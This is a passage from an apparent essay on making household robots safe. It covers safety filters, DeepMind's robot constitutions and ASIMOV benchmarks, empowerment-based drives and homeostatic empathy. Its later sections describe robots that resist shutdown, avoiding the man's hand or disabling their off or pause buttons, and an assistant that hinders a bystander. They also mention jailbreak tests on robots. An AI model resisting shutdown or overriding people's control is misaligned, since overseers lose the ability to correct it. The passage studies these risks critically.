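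Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the line of code that combined the scores. When the robot used its own score instead of hers, it became competitive and walked to the correct button whatever she did. When it used her score with a minus sign, it became aggressive. It pointed her to the wrong button if she was about to choose correctly, and did nothing if she was about to lose.

In this experiment, the threat to the rule comes from people who can edit the code. A robot that learns through its drives cannot edit a rule kept in separate code. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots confirm their rules with a secure server before they could operate. They did not expect this to deter a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse requires legislation.

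### Changing an action as little as possible

The consequence engine works through a list of possible actions and rejects some. Control engineers have a more mathematical version, called a safety filter, which suits continuous quantities such as speed. The filter changes an action only as much as needed to keep the robot within a set of safe states.

The designer describes that set with a function h, which is zero or more in safe states and negative in all others. A state only counts as safe if the robot can also stay safe from there. Ten centimetres from the man's chair at full speed does not qualify, even though nothing has happened yet. If x is the present state and f predicts the next one, the filter carries out the action u that is closest to the proposed action and satisfies

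h(f(x, u)) ≥ 0

Suppose the robot is driving in a straight line towards the man's chair. It can slow down by at most 1 metre per second every second, and the filter checks it every half second. At a speed of v it will cover 0.5v metres before the next check and then need v²/2 metres to stop. If the chair is d metres away, the condition becomes

d − 0.5v − v²/2 ≥ 0

(This ignores the short time the robot takes to reach its new speed.)

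With the chair 1 metre away, the learning system outputs a speed of 1.5 metres per second. The left-hand side is 1 − 0.75 − 1.125 = −0.875, so the filter has to reduce the speed. At 1 metre per second, the left-hand side is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is just acceptable. If the learning system had output 0.6 metres per second, it would have been 0.52 and the filter would have changed nothing.

| Distance to the chair | Speed requested | Speed allowed |
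|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.375 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.12 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.2 m/s |

As long as the robot respects these limits, full braking will stop it short of the chair, so the filter always has a safe action left. We can know how fast the robot can be going one metre from the man without knowing its motives or why it is hurrying. Learned values can't provide this predictability. The robot can also slowly approach a man who has fallen and bring him the phone, which a robot that freezes two metres from any person can't do.

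The guarantee holds only if the designer's assumptions are correct. If spilled water halves the robot's braking, a robot that the filter allowed to travel at 1 metre per second will hit the chair at about 0.7 metres per second. The man may also get up and walk towards the robot. If the filter has to allow for him walking at 1 metre per second, the permitted speed from 1 metre away drops from 1.0 to 0.3 metres per second. The designer has to decide which bad cases to cover, and each one makes the robot slower even when nothing goes wrong.

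### Rules in ordinary language

A limit on distance or speed is easy to write as a formula, but a rule about handing hot coffee to a child is much harder. Engineers can write such rules in English for robots that run on vision-language models.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, researchers at Google DeepMind put a constitution, a set of written rules, at the start of a model's prompt. They then add an image, a description of the situation and an instruction, and ask the model whether the instruction violates the constitution. In one example, a robot chef was told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered that this was a violation, cited the rule about fire hazards, and proposed turning off the stove first.

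Most of these constitutions came from data. The researchers took a photograph of an ordinary home or office and had a model suggest how to make the scene more dangerous, such as by adding a small child beside the robot. An image generator made the change. The first model then wrote several contexts for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. The contexts matter because cutting off a table leg with a chainsaw may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler.

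The researchers measured how often a model using a constitution agreed with people about which instructions were undesirable. The best result was 84.3 per cent, higher than with constitutions written by people or with no constitution. An automatic procedure for amending the rules raised another constitution from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. Even in the best result, the model disagreed with people on about one question in six. This is not an accident rate, because many of the questions were deliberately close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, and people also disagree about what is desirable.

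A written constitution is only partly outside the learning system. Anyone can read and change the rules, but a trained neural network interprets them, and engineers can't inspect that interpretation as they can a formula for stopping distance. Researchers found that a long, very prescriptive constitution held up better when the underlying model was compromised, whereas a short one relied more on the model already being well behaved.

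### The ASIMOV benchmarks

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models understand physical danger well enough to do this kind of checking. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which is based on injury reports from American hospitals. In one report, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A model has to name the most likely injury and its severity, then judge how much it would help if the robot told the grandmother at once.

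The benchmark has 319 written scenarios of this kind and 287 generated videos of situations turning dangerous. It also has 164 images that come with a physical limit on the robot, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kilograms, and the model has to point only to objects within that limit.

In September 2025, the three leading models that Jindal and colleagues tested identified the most likely injury in 92.3 per cent of the written scenarios on average. They did worse at judging actions. The best score was 74 per cent for judging an action's effect on safety and 66 per cent for judging how severe the danger would be afterwards. These scores are more relevant to a filter, which has to rate what the robot is about to do. On the images with bodily limits, even the best model broke the limit 38.6 per cent of the time.

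Gemini 2.5 Pro also estimated the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury in the videos, and was off by 0.75 seconds on average. A robot moving at 1 metre per second covers 75 centimetres in that time. Smaller models that could run on the robot itself answer faster, but they generally scored lower.

Newer models have since replaced all of these. Jindal and colleagues also found that models did better with more time to reason, and that their own models outperformed every leading model on those tests after extra training on bodily limits.

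Google DeepMind's robots now have a division of labour that resembles Winfield's. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a reasoning model that plans tasks and a second model that turns the plan into movements. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe requests from the movement model, recognises when a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the reasoning model stopped a humanoid when someone came near and let it resume only once the area was clear.

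The most recent benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out in November 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2.5. It measures whether people can talk a robot into something dangerous by disguising the request. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that now supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5 per cent of these attempts, up from 82 per cent for the July model. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, gives 98.8 and 73.5 per cent for the same models, on 1,500 prompts. Both pairs of figures come from the company, and it is unclear why they differ. Either pair would be a large improvement, but at 98.8 per cent, about 18 of the 1,500 prompts still worked.

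Infobae also reports that safe completion of tasks rose by 33 per cent with obstacles nearby and by 43 per cent with people nearby. Without the starting rates, we can't tell how often the robot is still unsafe.

Outside testers have found worse results on earlier systems. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* describes research by Robocurve in which robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27 per cent of tests, and in 88 per cent when their camera images were poor. The difference suggests that a check can depend heavily on a clear picture. These results do not contradict Google's figures, which are for its new model.

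Google DeepMind is fairly cautious about what these layers can do. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of them a perfect barrier, and says that stopping for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card for the July reasoning model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), says it should not be used for safety-critical work, including healthcare, which would seem to rule out bringing an old man his medicine.

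Safety layers work best together when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three layers misses one hazard in ten. If they fail independently, only one hazard in a thousand gets past all three, but if they all rely on the same smeared camera, the figure could be close to one in ten. A simple distance sensor wired to the brakes may therefore add more safety than another language model looking at the same image.

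A general benchmark also cannot establish what a specific robot is authorised to do at a specific site. *ARC* (2026) makes this objection to ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests how a model behaves. Someone still has to decide whether the old man's robot may carry the pill bottle, and whether the robot may also open it.

### Harms the check leaves out, and lessons it prevents

An outside check covers only harms it can represent and predict. The stopping-distance filter has no variable for medicine, so it would not stop the robot from delivering a second dose. Winfield's engine simulated only ten seconds ahead, which is too short a time for an overdose to take effect. A constitution can include a rule about double doses, but the model applying it needs a record of the first dose. Outside checks therefore work much better against collisions, crushing and other quick physical harms than against harms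 that develop slowly or depend on what has happened out of view.

A check can also interfere with development, because a developmental robot learns by trying things. The check should stop it from trying dangerous actions, such as driving into a person at full speed. But a check designed to account for wet floors and sudden movements will also block many harmless actions, and a robot that can barely move near people will have trouble learning to hand someone a cup.

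If a filter stops a curious robot every time it reaches for something, the result soon becomes perfectly predictable, so learning progress drops to zero and the robot loses interest. This would be welcome if the robot was reaching for the stove knobs, but not if it was reaching for the man's outstretched hand.

A filter can change the motives the robot acquires. The schema network can illustrate this with invented numbers. Driving to the mat normally works 9 times out of 10, but when the man is nearby, the filter stops half of the trips that would have succeeded, so the reliability falls from 0.9 to 0.45. If driving to the mat is the robot's best option in both cases, "man nearby" gets a value of 0.45 − 0.9 = −0.45, and the robot learns to keep away from him. It will bump into him less often, but it is also less likely to be nearby when he falls.

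This is a good reason to prefer a filter that slows the robot over one that stops it. A slower trip still ends at the mat, so the schema stays reliable and the man does not become an obstacle. The designer should also have the filter report which action it carried out. Otherwise the robot will attribute the results of driving slowly to its command to drive fast, and its predictions will be wrong if anyone relaxes the filter.

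Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, suggests how people might decide when to relax the filter. In Robohub's *Beyond Asimov* (2016), he argues that no simple fixed set of rules is adequate, but that robots need simple rules for emergencies that leave no time to deliberate. He says robots should improve those rules through experience and criticism, and people should be careful about giving them power until they have handled a wide enough range of situations. For the old man's robot, this might mean starting with a limit of 0.3 metres per second near people and raising it after some months without an accident. But those months would be weak evidence of how the robot behaves at 1 metre per second, because the filter would have prevented it from moving that fast near people.

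## Can a general drive take the place of ethical rules?

A filter, a constitution and an injury detector all need someone to decide in advance what counts as harm. To avoid that decision, Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed giving the robot a general drive to keep people, and itself, able to act. They expected this drive to produce behaviour in the spirit of Asimov's laws. Like a curious robot, a robot with this drive computes its reward from its own model of the world, but the reward depends on what people or the robot could do next, not on how much the robot is learning.

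Salge and Polani expect the robot to have a main job alongside this drive, which they do not offer as a complete system of ethics. For example, a robot bringing an old man his lunch may have several equally quick routes to the table, and the drive would lead it to pick one that leaves his way to the door clear.

### Measuring what an agent can do

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later perceives. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. They noticed that many drives, from keeping blood sugar steady to accumulating money or leading a gang, help an organism keep or extend its control over its surroundings.

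Formally, empowerment is a channel capacity, which in communication theory is the most information that a channel can carry. Here the agent's action A is the input to the channel, and its next perception S is the output. If r is the present state of the world,

E(r) = max over p(a) of I(A; S), starting from r

where I is the mutual information between action and perception:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S, given A)

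H is entropy, as in the formula for predictive information, but here the agent's action replaces its present sensor reading. The maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) for the available actions. Empowerment therefore depends on what the agent could do, regardless of what it usually does.

If every action has one certain result, the second term is 0 and the empowerment is log₂ of the number of different results. For example, suppose an agent on a grid can stay where it is or move one square north, south, east or west. It perceives only which square it is on, and it stays put when a wall blocks its move.

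| Where the agent is | Squares it can reach in one step | One-step empowerment | Squares it can reach in two steps | Two-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Trapped | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

The agent in the corner still has five actions, but three of them leave it where it is.

An agent's empowerment depends on how many squares it can reach and how well it can control which one it reaches. If the floor is so slippery that every action lands the agent on one of five squares at random, its empowerment is 0. Partial control gives values between 0 and the value for full control. For example, a switch that reliably turns a lamp on or off gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment, while a switch that does the opposite a tenth of the time gives it 0.53 bits.

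In the simplest version, the agent predicts where each action would take it, calculates the empowerment there, and chooses the action that leads to the highest value. From the corner it would move along the wall, where it has 2 bits, and then into the open. Salge and Polani give the example of an agent at the top of a cliff. Having the option to jump adds to its empowerment, but it won't jump if it would be stuck at the bottom. If its footing is unreliable, it also stays away from the edge. In earlier simulations they cite, the same drive balanced a pendulum and stabilised a bicycle, although nobody had made balance a goal.

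### Three quantities for three laws

When a person is in the room with the robot, each has its own actions and perceptions. Salge and Polani use three of the four possible pairings of one set of actions with one set of perceptions. In each case, the robot chooses its own actions to increase the empowerment measured for that pairing.

| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose perceptions | Closest law |
|---|---|---|---|
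| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | Third (protect itself) |
| Human empowerment | The person's | The person's | First (protect people) |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's | Second (obey people) |

They simulated a robot and a person on a flat floor with obstacles, and mapped how each quantity changed with the robot's position.

In the first simulation, a safety mechanism shut the robot down whenever it got too close to the person. Robot empowerment was therefore 0 near the person and lower than normal for some distance beyond that. When the robot could predict more accurately where the person was heading, it could stay closer on the side the person was moving away from. But a robot with only this drive has no particular reason to be near anyone, and Salge and Polani expect it to drift away over time.

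A test of human empowerment added a laser that blocked the person's path but was harmless to the robot. The best position for the robot was in the laser's path, where its body blocked the beam so the person could pass. This was true only when the person was near the laser, since blocking it otherwise made no difference to what the person could do. Standing right next to the person scored badly because the robot got in the way.

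Transfer empowerment should keep the robot within the person's influence. In the simulation with the shutdown mechanism, transfer empowerment was highest in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance, where the person could stop the robot by stepping towards it or leave it running by stepping away. In another simulation, the robot copied the person's movements whenever it could see them, and transfer empowerment was high wherever it had a clear view. Salge and Polani point out that people could learn to direct such a robot by gesture, because it reacts the same way every time. This falls short of obeying spoken orders, and the copying was built into the simulation rather than discovered by the robot.

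They also describe a computer game in which a companion character, driven by a weighted sum of such quantities, faced two enemies alongside the player. The companion first escaped mortal danger, while the player took minor damage, and then killed both enemies. In a version where the player could shoot the companion, it avoided the player's line of fire because its model treated all the player's actions as equally likely. The designers corrected this by having it assume that the player would never kill it.

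Salge and Polani call their simulations proofs of principle. The simulations show which positions the robot would prefer when it already has a good model of the person. One physical robot used its own empowerment to stay out of tight spaces while following someone, but its programmers had hard-coded the following behavior, and the robot did not take the person's empowerment into account.

### Harm as a loss of options

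Empowerment offers a partial answer to James Kuffner's question about how to encode harm, because it is a number that many harms reduce. Suppose the old man can get from his chair to eight places in the flat within the period the robot considers, so his empowerment is 3 bits. If the robot parks in a doorway and cuts off four of those places, his empowerment drops to 2 bits. If he falls and can't get up, it drops to 0. The robot would rank the fall as worse than the blocked doorway without needing a rule about either or a definition of harm.

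Unlike the schema network, this robot can avoid injuries without first recording any. It only needs to predict that the man would be able to do less. It also has a reason to help, since clearing a path raises his empowerment, just as blocking one lowers it.

The robot would probably also have less reason to avoid a penalty by looking away from the man's chair. It now estimates what he could do, instead of getting its penalty from a detector that it can point elsewhere. If looking away makes that estimate less certain, his calculated empowerment goes down.

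The robot still has to recognise the man and know what he can do and perceive. Salge and Polani concede that this is hard, but expect a rough model of people to work for many robots and situations. A rough model could be dangerous in this flat. If it describes an average adult, the robot will assume the man can step over a cable it has left across the hall.

A developmental robot would have to learn the model from experience. Salge and Polani expect problems at first, because people are a source of noise to a robot that can't yet predict them, and noise lowers its empowerment. The robot may therefore avoid the people it needs to learn about. Salge and Polani suggest that it would need a properly organised socialisation, much as animals and children do, before anyone could be confident that it was safe.

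### Options and welfare

A person can have many options and still be badly off. A burn on the man's arm may leave him able to go everywhere he went before, so a robot that models only his position will not detect the harm. Salge and Polani acknowledge that the choice of sensors determines which abilities the robot protects. A designer could add the man's sense of pain to the model, but the formula would then measure how much he can control his pain, not how much he feels. Adding this sense would not raise the score of a man in constant pain that he can't influence, just as it would not raise the score of a man who never feels pain.

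The formula also counts all distinguishable outcomes equally. If the man can do four things, losing any one of them lowers the result by 0.42 bits, whether it is ringing his daughter or changing the television channel.

Dangerous options also count. Suppose a gate at the top of the stairs reduces the places a man can reach from eight to four. Opening it is worth 1 bit, so the robot has a reason to open it. The calculation assumes that he can choose freely among his actions, so it treats the stairs as just another place he could go. To account for the danger, the robot would have to model the chance that he stumbles and look far enough ahead to see that a broken hip would confine him to bed.

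Someone has to choose how far ahead the robot looks. Salge and Polani think their approach works best for obstruction and other effects that show up quickly. Looking further ahead takes a lot of computation, because an agent with five actions has nearly ten million possible sequences of ten steps. Approximations can reduce the computation, but the effects of a missed pill may take days to appear.

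A long horizon also has a drawback. When the man refuses his pills, a robot that looks ahead a few minutes will leave him alone, because refusing won't reduce his options in that time. A robot that looks ahead a year might calculate that he will be able to do more if he takes them, and pressure him to do so. Choosing the horizon therefore settles Weld and Etzioni's question about protecting people from themselves, without any discussion of it.

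### Weights and the off switch

A robot that uses all three quantities needs a way to combine them. Salge and Polani reject a strict ranking with human empowerment first, because almost any action makes some tiny difference to human empowerment, so the other two quantities would never matter. In their example, a robot following such a ranking would let every robot on earth be destroyed to avoid scratching one person.

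The obvious alternative is a weighted sum, but the weights can determine whether anyone can stop the robot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the man is reaching for the switch and has 3 bits of empowerment whatever the robot does. If the robot stays within reach, its own empowerment is 0.5 bits, because he may turn it off, and transfer empowerment is 1 bit, because he can decide whether it keeps running. If it moves away, its own empowerment is 2.3 bits and transfer empowerment is 0. With equal weights, staying scores 4.5 and leaving scores 5.3, so the robot leaves. If transfer empowerment counts double, staying scores 5.5 and leaving still scores 5.3, so the robot stays where he can reach the switch.

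Unlike the schema robot, a robot that values its own empowerment can learn to dodge the man's hand without first being switched off. It will keep away from the switch as soon as its model predicts that being off leaves it unable to act. Many other goals give a robot some reason to keep running, but here the designer has deliberately built in self-preservation, as the counterpart of the Third Law. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that an assistant trained to empower itself would be a general power-seeker.

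The correction from the computer game would not help much here. A robot that assumed the man would never switch it off would stop avoiding his hand, but it would start again as soon as it learned from experience that the assumption was wrong.

Salge and Polani suspect that the weights may be unnecessary. A robot that looked far enough ahead and cared only about human empowerment might preserve itself because people will need it later, and respond to them because doing so extends what they can do. They did not test this conjecture. Such a design would remove the robot's separate interest in its own survival, which seems to me the riskiest part of the proposal, but "human empowerment" would then have to mean the empowerment of some particular person.

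### The person nobody asked the robot to help

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington studied how helping one person affects others. They simulated three agents on a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each headed for a goal, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one. The third agent, an assistant, learned by reinforcement learning to help the user.

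In one version, the assistant's reward was the user's empowerment over the next three steps. The researchers used a variant called effective empowerment, which drops the maximum from the formula and takes the person's pattern of actions as given. In the other version, the reward came from helping the user towards a goal the assistant had inferred. Neither reward included the bystander's empowerment.

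A bystander counted as disempowered if it had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. For each set of abilities, the table gives the share of 100 layouts in which this happened.

| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
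| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant hindered the bystander without any motive to harm it. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander started boxed into a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it never helped the user.

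Empowerment did better than goal inference in every row, although the difference was statistically clear only in the last two. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-directed assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's progress. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random, so the empowerment assistant had less to gain from freezing it.

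The percentages depend heavily on the set-up. The program that generated the layouts put boxes next to the user, presumably to give the assistant something to help with, and a small grid makes conflicts over space likely. It is also odd to compare the assistant with one that acts at random, because a random assistant will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident. Leaving someone in a corner therefore counts as disempowering them, even if they would have been just as stuck with no assistant. The results show that the problem can arise easily, but we can't infer from them how often it would arise in a flat.

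Yang and colleagues also proved that a bystander ends up with less empowerment if an assistant chooses actions that help the user but reduce the bystander's empowerment often enough for the losses to exceed any gains the bystander makes elsewhere. This theorem is nearly true by definition. It identifies what to measure, but it doesn't predict which assistants will behave this way.

One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on 110 layouts, in 106 of which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached significantly fewer goals. Similarly, if the old man's robot also took account of his nurse, he would sometimes have to wait for his tea. Yang and colleagues gave both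 people equal weight, but other weightings are possible.

### Sharing power among several people

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, designed a measure for several people from the start, though not as a reply to Yang and colleagues. They also object that channel capacity has no clear connection to whether people can achieve their goals. Their robot considers a wide range of goals that a person might have, without guessing which of them the person actually has. For each goal it estimates C, the probability that the person would achieve it, reduced for delay. The person's power is then

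power = log₂ (sum of C² over all possible goals)

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit. If each outcome is only a coin toss, the person has log₂ (0.25 + 0.25) = −1 bit. Squaring C makes reliable options count for more. (The exponent only has to be greater than 1, but Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is the natural choice.)

They combine the power of different people by the formula

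group power = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξ × power))

where ξ sets how strongly the robot protects those with the least. Let ξ be 1, and suppose that the man and his nurse have 3 bits each. The group power is −log₂ (1/8 + 1/8) = 2. If the robot then helps him up to 5 bits and leaves her with 1, the plain sum is still 6, but the group power drops to 0.91. No further gain for him could make up for her loss, since even with unlimited power for him the group power would only approach 1. With ξ = 3, taking away one person's last bit can't be offset by any gain to seven others who started with 1 bit each.

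The estimates of C also allow for human mistakes. Suppose the robot offers the man a menu and he chooses with limited accuracy. At one plausible setting of the model, he picks what he wants 60 per cent of the time from six options, but only 28 per cent from twenty. Six options give him 1.09 bits and twenty give him 0.65, so the robot offers about six. A robot that maximised channel capacity would instead keep adding options.

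The robot also has a reason to check orders. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person makes a mistake one time in ten and slightly prefers quick results. Asking for confirmation once raises the person's chance of getting the right result, discounted for delay, from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly because it adds more delay.

The result for the off switch is less reassuring. Heitzig and Potham analysed a robot that could disable two buttons a person might press, one to pause it and one to destroy it. Under most settings, the robot disabled the destroy button, because losing the robot would permanently reduce what the person could do. It usually left the pause button working, unless a pause was too likely or would reduce what the person could do by too much. In one numerical example, the person had 100 bits with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot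 kept the pause button only if the chance of a pause at each step was below about one in eleven.

The robot in this example disables its off switch even though it has no interest in its own survival, so removing robot empowerment from the sum does not guarantee a working off switch. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether this is undesirable, since the robot resists only when resisting increases human power by its own measure. I think it is undesirable in a household, because people most need to stop a robot when its model of them is wrong, and the robot uses that same model to decide whether to let them. A man who keeps pausing his robot probably has a reason, but the frequent pausing leads the robot to disable the button.

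Heitzig and Potham's evidence is entirely theoretical. They proved that a list of conditions, such as giving priority to people with less power, leads to formulas of this shape, although for C they chose the simplest form that met the conditions. They then worked out what an ideal robot would do in a few toy situations, including the menu and the buttons. They only conjecture that it would follow social norms, usually divide resources equally, and hand someone a dangerous object only if it expected no harm. They also suspect that it might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people achieve more. They left large-scale calculation and testing for later work.

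This approach still depends on value judgements, but it makes them explicit. Someone has to define the set of possible goals and set the formulas' seven parameters, which control such things as how much to favour the less powerful and how much the future counts.

### An assistant that stops at a choice

Tests with real people have so far involved software. Ellis and colleagues trained language-model assistants to suggest code while someone is programming. Their method assumes that programmers gain little influence over the finished program by writing the predictable code themselves. They cut existing programs off at random points and had a language model estimate how predictable the continuation was. They then trained the assistants to write only the predictable part and stop where the programmer had a real choice.

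In a study with 18 programmers, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to an untrained one that stopped after 20 tokens (short pieces of text). They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. In a separate test, a language model played the programmer on difficult coding problems. With this assistant, it succeeded on average nearly three times as often as with one trained by ordinary imitation.

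This is good evidence that an assistant can be more useful when it leaves decisions to the user. It is weaker evidence for empowerment as a drive, because the assistant never calculates what the programmer could do. Its training used a threshold for predictability, which Ellis and colleagues connect to empowerment through several approximations. The assistant is also very different from a developmental robot. It has no body, it doesn't learn its own concepts from the effects of its actions, and a programmer can easily ignore its bad suggestions.

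A robot in the old man's flat could still follow the same policy by bringing the pill bottle, water and his glasses, which he needs whatever he decides, and then leaving the pills to him. To do this, it would need to distinguish decisions, such as taking the pills, from preparation, such as fetching the water. Ellis and colleagues were able to estimate this distinction from thousands of finished programs, but a robot that has developed in one flat has only one man's behaviour to learn from.

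## Can concern for others grow out of a robot's own needs?

A robot that protects a person's options loses nothing itself when that person suffers. Some researchers think a robot will care about what happens to people only if things can also go well or badly for the robot itself.

*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) points out that people often define machine intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals. The authors think an intelligent agent should have its own overarching goal of preserving itself. Living things do this through homeostasis, and in creatures with minds, feelings express how well the body is doing. Man and Damasio propose building machines on the same principle, using soft robotics, which makes robot bodies from flexible materials. They hope such machines would have an equivalent of feelings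 and might care about what they do.

Chella (2023), in *Artificial consciousness*, summarises Man and Damasio's proposal for how a robot's concern for itself might lead to concern for others. The robot could associate disturbances of its internal balance with negative feelings and a return to balance with positive ones. With something like feelings, it could also feel some empathy for people. But needs and a vulnerable body don't guarantee empathy, since a cat has both and shows no concern for the mouse.

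In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Man and Damasio, make the stronger claim that vulnerable, fully empathic AI is necessary for protecting people. They write that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising emotions and performing suitable responses, and they think that leaving out feeling promotes sociopathic behaviour. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable explains that human sociopaths also learn how to react to other people's emotions without sharing them, which hardly stops them from doing harm. Damasio tells her that an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

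Calling empathy "necessary" seems too strong for the old man's robot, because a filter that slows the robot near his chair protects his feet without it. The argument is stronger for harms that nobody has written a rule about. Jonas Kaplan, another member of the group, tells Crable that a model flexible enough to do useful things nobody anticipated will also be able to do unanticipated harm.

### Starting with pain

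In *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics* (2019), Minoru Asada, a roboticist at Osaka University, proposes a more detailed route from a robot's own body to morality. Asada suggests giving a robot a nervous system for pain. The robot would then develop a counterpart of mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another animal do the same thing. This might let the robot feel pain in others, first as simple contagion and later as empathy and compassion. A basic morality would follow, and the robot could become both a moral agent and something people have moral duties towards.

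Asada and his colleagues have built a soft touch sensor for the first step. Four flat coils sit beneath a piece of silicone rubber that contains a disc of iron particles. Pressing the rubber moves the disc, which changes the coils' electrical properties. In Asada, *Artificial Pain*, a conference version of the proposal, the sensor distinguishes a rubbing finger from a hammer blow because the hammer produces a sharper signal.

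For the second step, Asada cites a computer model by Nagai and colleagues. A robot with blurred vision cannot tell its own movements from someone else's, so it links the sight of both to its own motor commands. The early links remain after its vision improves, so seeing another person move still activates the robot's own commands for that movement. Asada thinks the same process could extend to emotions. The robot would see someone in pain, recall a similar experience of its own, and act to reduce that person's pain. He suggests this could be a solution to Asimov's First Law.

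Yue (2022), in *The Making of Imago Hominis*, objects that Asada presents no empirical evidence that the implanted system would make a robot feel pain, or that the robot would then become aware of pain in others. The touch sensor is not such evidence, since a bathroom scale also distinguishes a light load from a heavy one. Asada himself calls the last stage, the generation of moral behaviour, "the story of fantasy" for now.

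Better sensors would not solve another problem. If the robot really does suffer when it sees the old man in pain, it can end its own suffering either by helping him or by leaving the room.

### Reward as a fall in drive

Researchers can test part of the argument without settling whether a machine feels anything, because they can write needs as a formula. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, did this to explain how an animal's bodily needs shape what it learns. Each internal variable, such as blood sugar or temperature, has a set point, which is its preferred value. The drive D measures how far the body is from its set points, and the reward for an action is the resulting fall in drive:

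reward = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose a robot's battery has a set point of 1, meaning fully charged, and D is the square of the shortfall. Charging from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers D from 0.64 to 0.36, for a reward of 0.28. Charging from 0.8 to 1 lowers D from 0.04 to 0, for a reward of 0.04. The same amount of electricity gives the emptier robot seven times the reward, and a full robot gains nothing from more. A robot with a fixed reward for each visit to the charger would have an incentive to keep going back, even when full.

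Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises these rewards also minimises its total deviation from the set points, provided that later rewards and deviations count for less. Without that condition, a later fall in drive cancels each rise, so an agent that starved for a week and then ate would receive the same total reward as one that ate regularly.

The theory also covers preparing for a need before it arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin reanalysed, animals received the same signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the signal came without the alcohol, the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent with this reward learned the same response. A household robot might similarly learn to charge before the old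 man gets up and starts asking for things.

As in McCauley's network, the man matters to these rewards only if he affects the robot's battery.

### Three tests with two agents

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) asked what has to be added to such an agent before it will help another. Their simplest task was inspired by experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. In the task, one simulated agent, the possessor, has food, while the other, the partner, has none and cannot act.

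Each agent's energy is either high or low. At every step, high energy has a 0.1 chance of dropping to low, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. The agent with the food can eat it, which sets its own energy to high, or pass it to its partner, which sets the partner's energy to high. An episode ends when either agent's energy has been low for ten steps in a row, or after 2,000 steps.

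The possessor uses reinforcement learning, and its reward is how much its drive falls. Yoshida and Man compared four versions that differ in what the possessor observes and what counts towards its drive.

| Condition | Observes the partner's energy | Partner's drive counts |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes |

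In the last two conditions, the possessor's drive is

D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner)

They trained each version 20 times. With no empathy, the possessor rarely passed food, and episodes stayed short however long it trained. Letting it observe the partner's energy made almost no difference. With affective or full empathy, it learned to keep both agents fed, and the episodes became long. With affective empathy alone, the possessor could not tell when its partner needed food, so it passed food often regardless. With full empathy, it passed food more selectively, when the partner's energy was low.

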